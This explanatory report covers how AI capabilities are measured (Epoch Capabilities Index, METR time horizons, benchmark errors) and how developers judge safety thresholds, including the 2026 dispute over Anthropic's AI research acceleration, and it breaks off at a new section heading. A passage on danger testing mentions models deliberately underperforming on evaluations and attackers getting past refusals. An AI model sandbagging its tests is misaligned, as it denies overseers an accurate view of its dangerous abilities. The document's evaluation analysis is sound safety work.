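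Test questions often stop being secret when a benchmark's creators publish them for others to use. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) compared twenty models on previously private questions, but warns that a new benchmark can become partly contaminated within a few months.

Renewed tests replace old questions with new ones before the old ones can spread. The safest version uses questions about events that haven't happened yet. Ding and Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four AI agents predict all 104 matches of the tournament before kickoff, so the results couldn't be in any training data or on the web.

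But a model released after the tournament can't take that test under the same conditions, and the next set of matches may be easier or harder to predict. Evaluators would have to rerun the older models on the new questions, and developers may have withdrawn some of those models by then. The test also has too few questions to separate models of similar ability by accuracy alone, since 104 predictions at 50% accuracy give a standard error of almost 5 percentage points.

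## Can many benchmarks be combined into one scale for all models?

Evaluators keep replacing benchmarks, so two models released a year or two apart may have few or no tests in common. They often replace a benchmark because of saturation, which means the leading models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Harder tests don't help with older models, most of which would score about zero on FrontierMath. Epoch AI and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, have each built a scale meant to cover models of very different strength.

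### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method from education, where examiners compare students who took different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original version. Each model $m$ gets an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. An S-shaped curve links them to the expected score:

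$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of ability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

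Software then fits the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Only relative positions on the scale are meaningful, so Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

An invented example shows how the method compares two models that share no benchmark. Model A took only benchmark X and model B took only benchmark Y, but model C took both:

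| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82% | – |
| Model B | – | 50% |
| Model C | 73% | 27% |

Solving the formula for ability, with $s$ for the score, gives

$$C_m=D_b+\frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Suppose both slopes are 0.1 and C's ability is 150. C scores 73% on X, so X's difficulty is 140, 10 points below C's ability. C scores 27% on Y, so Y's difficulty is 160, 10 points above. Model A's 82% on X corresponds to an ability of about 155, and model B's 50% on Y corresponds to 160. B is stronger, although its score is 32 percentage points lower. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the software needs several models per benchmark to estimate them.

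The curve also shows what saturation does to a comparison. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right and the benchmark's difficulty and slope are known, the standard error of its estimated ability is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_b\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

With 198 questions and a slope of 0.21, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is 0.7 points if it scores 50%, 1.6 points at 95% and 3.4 points at 99%. Very low scores are as uninformative as very high ones. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high because hardly any model had yet done well on them.

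### What the index assumes

The index treats ability as a single number, an assumption that Ho and colleagues chose for simplicity and acknowledge isn't true. It still works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves account for about 81% of the variance in scores on average. But some of the errors vary by model family. Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which tests models on images, while Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted on GeoBench.

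Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a more recent case, in which Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software benchmarks alone. If the index had included more software benchmarks, Fable 5.1 might have come first overall. The benchmarks' weights are also partly arbitrary. In the original method, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without changing any questions or answers.

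The index also needs enough overlap in the benchmarks used to test different models. If one group of models had been tested only on old benchmarks and another only on new ones, the software could move the whole second group up or down the scale without changing any predicted score. Epoch AI therefore leaves out models with few usable results.

A third assumption is that test setups don't differ systematically between models. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself in a consistent way, but it collects other scores from outside sources, where the scaffold often varies from model to model. The formula has no term for the setup, which causes errors if only some models get a better scaffold. If the scaffold helps every model on a benchmark about equally, the benchmark just looks easier and the omission is harmless.

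Suppose someone had tested model C on benchmark Y with a better scaffold, and it had scored 38% instead of 27%. Epoch AI found an equally large difference, 11 points, for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified. Y's estimated difficulty would then be about 155 instead of 160. Model B's estimated ability would also drop to 155, the same as A's, although nobody had retested A or B. A real benchmark usually has many linking models like C, so a single unusual score changes the other estimates much less.

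### How the choice of scores can bias the scale

Many models have several scores on the same benchmark, for example with different amounts of reasoning. According to the website Aigazine, the index now uses each model's highest score across all settings. This makes sense for a best-effort comparison, but it favors models that evaluators have tested in more settings. As with repeated private tests, the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. With five equally good settings and a standard deviation of 2 points, it is too high by about 2.3 points on average. Near the middle of WeirdML's curve, 2.3 percentage points correspond to a little over 1 ECI point. This advantage is small, but the same model may get it on every benchmark.

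Developers' own results create a larger risk, because developers choose which ones to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges that these results might be cherry-picked. It explains that a model with a general ECI of 155 can perform on math benchmarks like one with a general ECI of 160. If the developer published only math results and nobody else tested the model, it would score about 160. The four-benchmark minimum wouldn't prevent this, since all four could be math tests.

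Epoch AI reduces the problem by running its own tests and by collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable. This helps most with well-known models, but it doesn't help when developers train for the benchmarks themselves, since independent testers would get the same inflated scores. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose files are public, do this more aggressively. The index may therefore understate how far these models lag behind the leading commercial ones.

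### What the 2026 revision changed

In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which assigns probabilities to a range of plausible values for each ability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models as the main benefits. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. The scores hardly changed, moving by about 1 point on average among models stronger than GPT-4.

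The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If $\mu$ is a model's expected score and $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise level, the actual score should vary around $\mu$ with a standard deviation of

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

With $\sigma_b=0.1$, that is 10 percentage points for an expected score of 50% and 6 points for one of 90%. A benchmark scored with inconsistent setups tends to have a higher noise level and so less influence on the index. But if one developer's setups are always more generous than everyone else's, the method will count the advantage as ability. The 72% for Astra doesn't account for that possibility.

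Epoch AI's software replaces perfect scores with 99.9%, because the statistical distribution it uses can't produce exactly 100%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the results. Near 100%, a small change in score can correspond to a large change in ability. On ARC-AGI's curve, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to an ability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% corresponds to 44 points. A model's other scores limit this effect, and Epoch AI now requires at least four between 10% and 90%.

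Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 that month, 5 points above Astra's 169. On a benchmark where Astra scores 50%, a model 5 points ahead would be expected to score about 60% if the benchmark's slope is like WeirdML's and 74% if it is like ARC-AGI's. Astra's score had risen from the 166 that Lee gave. Such shifts are normal because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change without the model being retested.

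Researchers also use these scales to judge whether progress is speeding up. Anthropic does this with its own version of the index, and METR did it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But when Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method still falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

### METR's time horizon

An ECI score can be interpreted only by comparing it with other models' scores. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time people need to complete a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

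METR had about 230 tasks in the version it used in early 2026, most of them in software and research. They ranged from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. Each model usually attempted each task eight times. METR then fitted a curve for the probability of success:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. METR can therefore estimate a task's difficulty without results from other models, but it has to assume that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

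Software chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely. Each task gets less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks. METR estimates the margin of error by randomly redrawing the task families, tasks and attempts many times and repeating the fit each time.

The same curve gives the horizon for other success rates. The 80% horizon is $h\times(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which is about a tenth of the 50% horizon when $\beta=0.6$. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

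METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A researcher who helped develop the measure wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models attempt the same tasks, but he still saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

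The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work on its own, and models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. It also doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. When METR applied the method to tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

### How modeling choices move the estimate

Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's software penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Strong models succeed at most of the tasks, so their success falls to 50% near the end of the range that the tasks cover. A shallower curve reaches 50% later, which gives a longer horizon. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

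METR then tried other defensible choices. These are the results for Opus 4.6, which was the leading model at the time:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard, after the correction | 12 hours |
| Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |

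In the second row, the model's horizon gets shorter even though it is credited with more successes. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make it shallower. Without those failures, the curve can fall more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter task length. An evaluator could therefore shorten a model's reported horizon by fixing a bug that caused it to fail easy tasks.

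The 40% drop without public tasks is better evidence of how much a few long tasks can matter than of contamination. Almost all of it came from a handful of tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and METR considers the high scores on them legitimate. Anthropic also told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks.

All four values lie within the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. When it introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). The measured gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4 therefore at least doubled, although the models themselves had not changed.

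Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. It is therefore much easier for a model to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

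The 80% horizon is more contested. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's figures are about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. Two people who work on METR's analysis replied that its curve already reflects most of this variation. One of them had built a similar model, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. With disagreements this large, an 80% horizon is a poor basis for deciding what to delegate to a model. The paper also found that four different growth curves fit past progress about equally well but lead to very different forecasts.

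### Why measurement is getting harder

Long tasks are expensive to create and to time. A statistician who works with METR said in a comment on the reanalysis that only about five of the roughly 30 longest tasks in METR's set had measured human times, and that researchers had estimated the rest. METR found that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. If a model solves nearly all of the long tasks, the results give only a lower limit on its horizon, and the upper end of the interval depends mostly on the shape of the curve.

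METR responded in November 2026 by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. In one new task, models had to design tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But progress remained exponential on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

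Automatic checks make a test cheap and repeatable, but developers can use the same kind of check to train their models. As a result, models improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure. Tests of judgment avoid some of this bias, but they need human graders, who are slow and may disagree. A time horizon measured on automatically checked tasks may not apply to tasks that require judgment.

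### Which errors average out

Adding benchmarks works like adding questions to a single test. It reduces random error, such as the effect of a prompt that happens to suit a model on one benchmark, but not systematic error. Suppose that each benchmark gives an estimate of a model's ability with a random error of 4 points, and that the developer's generous setups add another 2 points on every benchmark:

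| Number of benchmarks | Random error of the average | Error from the setups |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 2 |

With 64 benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1 point on either side of the average, so it will usually miss the true value. Selective publication, training on similar tasks and a faulty online service can all cause this kind of error.

Errors in answer keys are only partly random, because they fall on different questions in different benchmarks but always lower the strongest models' scores most. When a tenth of the official answers are wrong, a score of 98% drops to 88% and one of 50% to 45%. On a curve as steep as ARC-AGI's, that lowers the stronger model's estimated ability by about 9 points and the weaker one's by about 1. The index can partly compensate by fitting a shallower slope, but not if such errors are widespread. Mantell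 and Stewart (October 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had reviewed eight benchmarks and rated one as verified and three as flawed. The other four didn't provide enough information for a verdict.

Errors that affect all models equally matter less for a comparison. If METR overestimates the human time for every task by 50%, all the time horizons are 50% too long, but their order and ratios stay the same. Overestimating only the longest tasks would inflate the strongest models' horizons most and make progress look faster than it is.

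The two scales agree closely, which is somewhat reassuring. Ho and colleagues found that a model's estimated ability accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of its time horizon, even though the index didn't use METR's tasks. But both scales relied mostly on automatically scored tasks, which developers train heavily for, so both could overstate how good the models are at work that can't be scored automatically.

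## How do measurement choices affect whether a danger threshold counts as crossed?

An error of a few points in a test score can matter a great deal when a developer is deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, though it rarely matters to someone choosing a model for office work. The leading developers make that decision about safeguards under a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards apply once their models reach given levels of dangerous ability.

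### How the frameworks use test results

Most thresholds in these frameworks describe an ability or an effect, often by comparing it with something else. For AI that speeds up AI research, three developers chose different comparisons (the entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from their 2025 frameworks):

| Developer | What has to happen | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | The fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much |
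| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI research becomes fully automatic, for example with a generation's progress in a fifth of the time | The pace of 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | AI speeds up AI progress substantially | Historical rates |

Anthropic calls its threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, crossing it requires Anthropic to observe or expect its overall progress to be twice as fast as before. AI's automation of research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

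Every comparison adds a second quantity to measure, and an error in the baseline affects the verdict as much as an error in the new model's score. The choice of baseline also affects the verdict. For biological weapons, OpenAI's "High" level depends on how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. The same model would look less dangerous compared with today's search engines, which include AI.

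None of the three developers decides from a test score alone whether a threshold has been crossed. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with an alert level that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues for an overall level of risk based on all the evidence, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has rules for outside reviews of these reports.

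Anthropic's original policy left less room for such arguments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy tied required safeguards to capability levels and committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic revised the policy substantially in February 2026.

### Why it is harder to rule a danger out

A model that breaks into a well-defended test system without cheating is clearly capable of doing so, but a failed attempt shows only that it didn't break in with the tools, budget and prompts it was given. To rule out the danger, evaluators have to show that the model would also fail with the best setup a determined attacker could realistically build. OpenAI used this reasoning when it announced that it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level for Astra.

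Chance alone makes this hard. Suppose a model fails a task in all of $n$ independent attempts. The success rates compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, run from zero up to

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model fails all 10 attempts at a task, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 26%. At that rate, it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 10 attempts, so an attacker who gets no more attempts than the evaluator could still be very likely to succeed. It takes about 300 straight failures to bring the limit down to 1%.

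This calculation also assumes that the attacker uses the evaluator's setup. People outside the company can keep improving the tools and prompts for months after a release, so an evaluator also has to judge what the model could do with those improvements.

Evaluators can allow for this with a safety margin. Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous at about 60% on a hacking test, and a new model scores 50%. Changing the scaffold has moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points. If the evaluators have tried only one scaffold and expect a similar range on their own test, they should raise the alarm at 45%, which the new model has already passed. The margin will cause false alarms, which lead to unnecessary delays or safeguards. Better elicitation lets evaluators shrink the margin, so developers have a practical reason to fund it.

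The model's own behavior can also lower the score. Many models refuse dangerous requests, but an attacker may find a way around the refusals, so evaluators need to test a version without them. A capable model could also underperform on purpose, which can't be determined from the score alone. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* describes checks for this in GPT-5 and assurances that METR requested from OpenAI.

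### Which way each error pushes the verdict

Most common testing mistakes make a model look less dangerous than it is:

| Error | Usual effect on the apparent danger |
|---|---|
| Weak scaffold or missing tools | Too low |
| Small budget or few attempts | Too low |
| Unreadable answers or failed requests counted as wrong | Too low |
| Refusals or deliberate underperformance | Too low |
| Wrong answer keys | Too low, especially for strong models |
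| Leaked questions or solutions | Too high |
| Unfinished answers left out | Usually too high |
| Setup changed between two model versions | Either |

Under-elicitation is therefore a safety problem as well as an accuracy problem. When a model scores too low on a commercial leaderboard, its developer has good reason to find the fault. In a danger test, the same fault lets the developer release the model sooner and with fewer safeguards, so a team under deadline has little incentive to look for it.

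A model's results on cybersecurity tests can depend heavily on its token budget. In early 2026, the British AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. With 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps. Increasing the budget to 100 million tokens improved models' results by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off, and required no extra skill from the attacker. An evaluation that stopped at 10 million tokens would therefore have applied only to attackers who stop there too.

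A software fault can change the conclusion even more. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval because the response limit was set too low, and a safety reviewer who believed that score would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing about computer security. An error that large is easy to notice, but a parsing fault that lowers a score from 60% to 50% is much harder to spot and could do just as much harm near a threshold.

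A larger budget doesn't always help. In the joint exercise by several governments' AI institutes, it hardly improved one model's Cybench score. This result supports the claim that the budget wasn't the reason for the model's failures, a claim the evaluators could make only after doing the longer runs.

Leaked solutions, by contrast, can make a test score overstate the danger, because a model that remembers how to solve a public hacking challenge may fail against a system it has never seen. This is less clear for tests of knowledge, since the steps for making a toxin are equally useful to an attacker whether the model memorized them or worked them out. Evaluators should therefore ask whether the attacker's task would be as familiar to the model as the test was.

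A changed test setup can hide a large improvement between two model versions or show one that didn't happen. Suppose an older model scored 40% and the new one would score 52% in the same setup. If the developer has since switched to software that lowers the new model's score by 10 points, it will see 42% and may treat the release as routine. If the new software instead raises the score by 10 points and the new model is no better than the old one, the developer will see an increase from 40% to 50%. Rerunning the old model in the new setup would reveal the mistake in both cases.

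### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest public dispute about a threshold in 2026 concerned the speed of AI research at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined internal benchmark scores, training data and staffing figures and interviewed around 15 employees. METR accepted free tokens from the company but no other payment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't retest them.

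METR relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main result, that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that ratio, one year at the recent pace yields roughly as much progress as two years at the earlier pace.

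A ratio of 1.9 is just below Anthropic's threshold of 2, but the interval extends well above and below that threshold. Brinsa explains that the interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which is far past Anthropic's threshold. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

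A small measurement error is enough to move the estimate across the threshold. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend on METR's chart at about 29 points per year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points per year, so the threshold would be about 30.5, which is 1.5 points per year above the recent trend. The chart also shows two pairs of models that dprkay takes to be different versions of the same model, and the scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points.

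The baseline is just as uncertain. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a line through its leading models up to Opus 4.6 and got an earlier rate of 13.6 points per year. Dividing 29 by 13.6 gives 2.1, above the threshold. The two rates come from different analyses, so 2.1 isn't a better estimate than 1.9, but a modest change in the baseline is enough to move the ratio across the threshold.

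### Why the ratio falls to 1.4 with other developers' models

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio dropped to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the same figure. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two interpretations of the difference.

The first possibility is that AECI understated Anthropic's earlier results. If so, the 1.9 ratio comes from dividing by a rate that is too low, and the true acceleration is smaller. If the recent rate is right, the earlier rate would have to be about 36% higher to bring the ratio down from 1.9 to 1.4.

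The second is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. Scores from heavily tuned models make a benchmark look easier than it is for models without such tuning. Including those scores could distort the scale on which METR measures Anthropic's progress, in which case 1.9 would be the better figure.

On the first reading, Anthropic is clearly short of a doubling on this measure, but on the second it is too close to that threshold for the index to show whether it has crossed. Tuning could also have inflated the main estimate. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR listed overfitting to benchmarks and Anthropic's comparatively slow earlier growth among the reasons its estimate might be too high. A test on new tasks that no developer had trained for would help separate these explanations.

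### A jump or a faster trend?

Claude Mythos Preview, released in the spring of 2026, scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend line, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only 1 point above the line. If Mythos was simply a larger model than its predecessors, it may have brought a single jump, after which progress continued at the old rate. A line drawn through points before and after such a jump will look steeper even if the rate never changed.

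Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this reading tenable for the released models but not for the full data. METR's chart includes newer models that Anthropic uses internally, and their scores continue to rise faster than the old trend. Mowshowitz reports that adding them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders can't check those scores. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had no plans to release one of its internal models, which appeared stronger than Mythos.

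A jump alone doesn't fit the internal models' scores, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits the data quite well. Anthropic's current rate would then be below a doubling. The same scores can therefore support either verdict on whether the threshold was crossed, depending on the shape of the trend line an analyst fits to them.

Epoch AI faces the same choice when it looks for acceleration across the industry. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, it compares a straight line with a line that bends once, separate trends for reasoning models, and several smooth curves. Developers could reduce the room for argument by choosing the type of curve, the models and the baseline period before they see the results.

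### What caused the acceleration?

Anthropic's second condition requires AI to be a plausible cause, and an index of scores can't establish that. In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offered a rival explanation for the faster rise in Anthropic's scores, which is that Anthropic may just have adopted the same training methods as other developers, but later. The industry's leading scores began to rise faster in 2024, when developers started training models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 and puts the increase in the rate at 90%. According to nostalgebraist, that increase came mainly from OpenAI, and the scores of Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025.

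On this account, the first condition could hold while the second fails. The account is somewhat persuasive because nobody credits the 2024 acceleration to AI research assistants, which were much weaker then. But similar patterns can have different causes, and METR had access to evidence that outsiders lack.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed a good deal in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

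The public can't judge how good the evidence is because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR had to cut key intermediate measures and its estimates of algorithmic progress, the kind of evidence that could distinguish nostalgebraist's explanation from METR's.

The answer also depends on what one measures. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. Still, it doesn't contradict a doubling of overall progress. Cotra reasons that training compute also drives progress, so algorithms would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, the necessary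 speed-up in labor is the square of the speed-up in algorithms:

$$2^2=4\quad\text{to}\quad3^2=9$$

Cotra raises this to around 10 because new improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. These are rough assumptions, and the close match with the poll may be luck. But a threshold set at twice the speed of individual researchers would have counted as crossed much earlier than one based on overall progress.

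### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

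Anthropic's wording was literally compatible with a ratio of 1.97, which is below 2, but it was misleading because no available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

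In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, METR published its assessment, which concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was likely about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team shared this view, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3. The next day, Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

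On 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Because the policy's wording is "observe or expect", Anthropic didn't need a measured ratio above 2. This is sensible for an early warning, since waiting for proof could mean acting too late, but it also makes the conclusion depend on forecasts that outsiders can't check.

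The ratio covers only tasks with clear goals, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. If models are improving more slowly at open-ended work, overall progress may not have doubled. METR also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, which makes recent gains harder to measure. Anthropic's decision to treat the threshold as met is reasonable given the risks of being late, but the public scores alone don't show that Anthropic's progress had doubled.

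### When expert judgment corrects the errors

Developers can reply that no single score decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. They run many tests, ask their staff and invite outside reviewers, and an experienced evaluator who sees a score of 0.3% will suspect a fault in the test software. This is a good answer as long as the different kinds of evidence don't all fail for the same reason.

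*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, is an example of good judgment. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Its argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had saturated most of the tests of autonomous work. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to 17% of the whole staff could disagree with them (at 95% confidence), and a larger sample wouldn't fix a badly worded question.

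METR judged that the survey was little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the sample size and the wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own tests had since shown that the model couldn't do research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those areas. This later evidence had different weaknesses from the report's evidence, so it could make up for the report's weaknesses.

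Adding tests helps much less when they share a fault. Suppose each of three tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

$$0.2^3=0.008$$

or 0.8%. Now suppose that half of each test's 20% comes from a weak scaffold that all three share. There is then a 10% chance that the scaffold makes every test miss the ability, so the chance that all three miss it is at least 10%, and no number of further tests with the same scaffold can lower it.

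Such faults can also affect outside reviews. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. If Anthropic's software had systematically lowered the benchmark scores, METR would have had only a few independent results to check them against. Similarly, METR's analysis in the November assessment could correct a poor choice of trend line but not a faulty score for a model it hadn't tested.

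Reviewers can also use information that scores don't include. METR could ask researchers what AI did in their work, compare their answers with internal training data, and look for bottlenecks that might keep faster coding from producing better models. These are checks on an index, but their value to anyone outside the company depends on trust, since readers see the conclusion but not most of the evidence.

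Judgment also gives a company room to reach the conclusion it wants. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to find a way around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed one if it is obviously dangerous. Acting on obvious danger would correct some errors from under-elicitation. Excusing models that seem harmless would correct some errors from leaked tests, but a developer eager to release a model could use the same argument when the test was right. An independent reviewer can object, but it may depend on the company for access. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access.

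## When can test scores show that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one?

In the European Union, a comparison with an older model can decide whether outside experts have to test a new one. This rule is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the code in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed it, according to the Commission (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

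### The safe reference model rule

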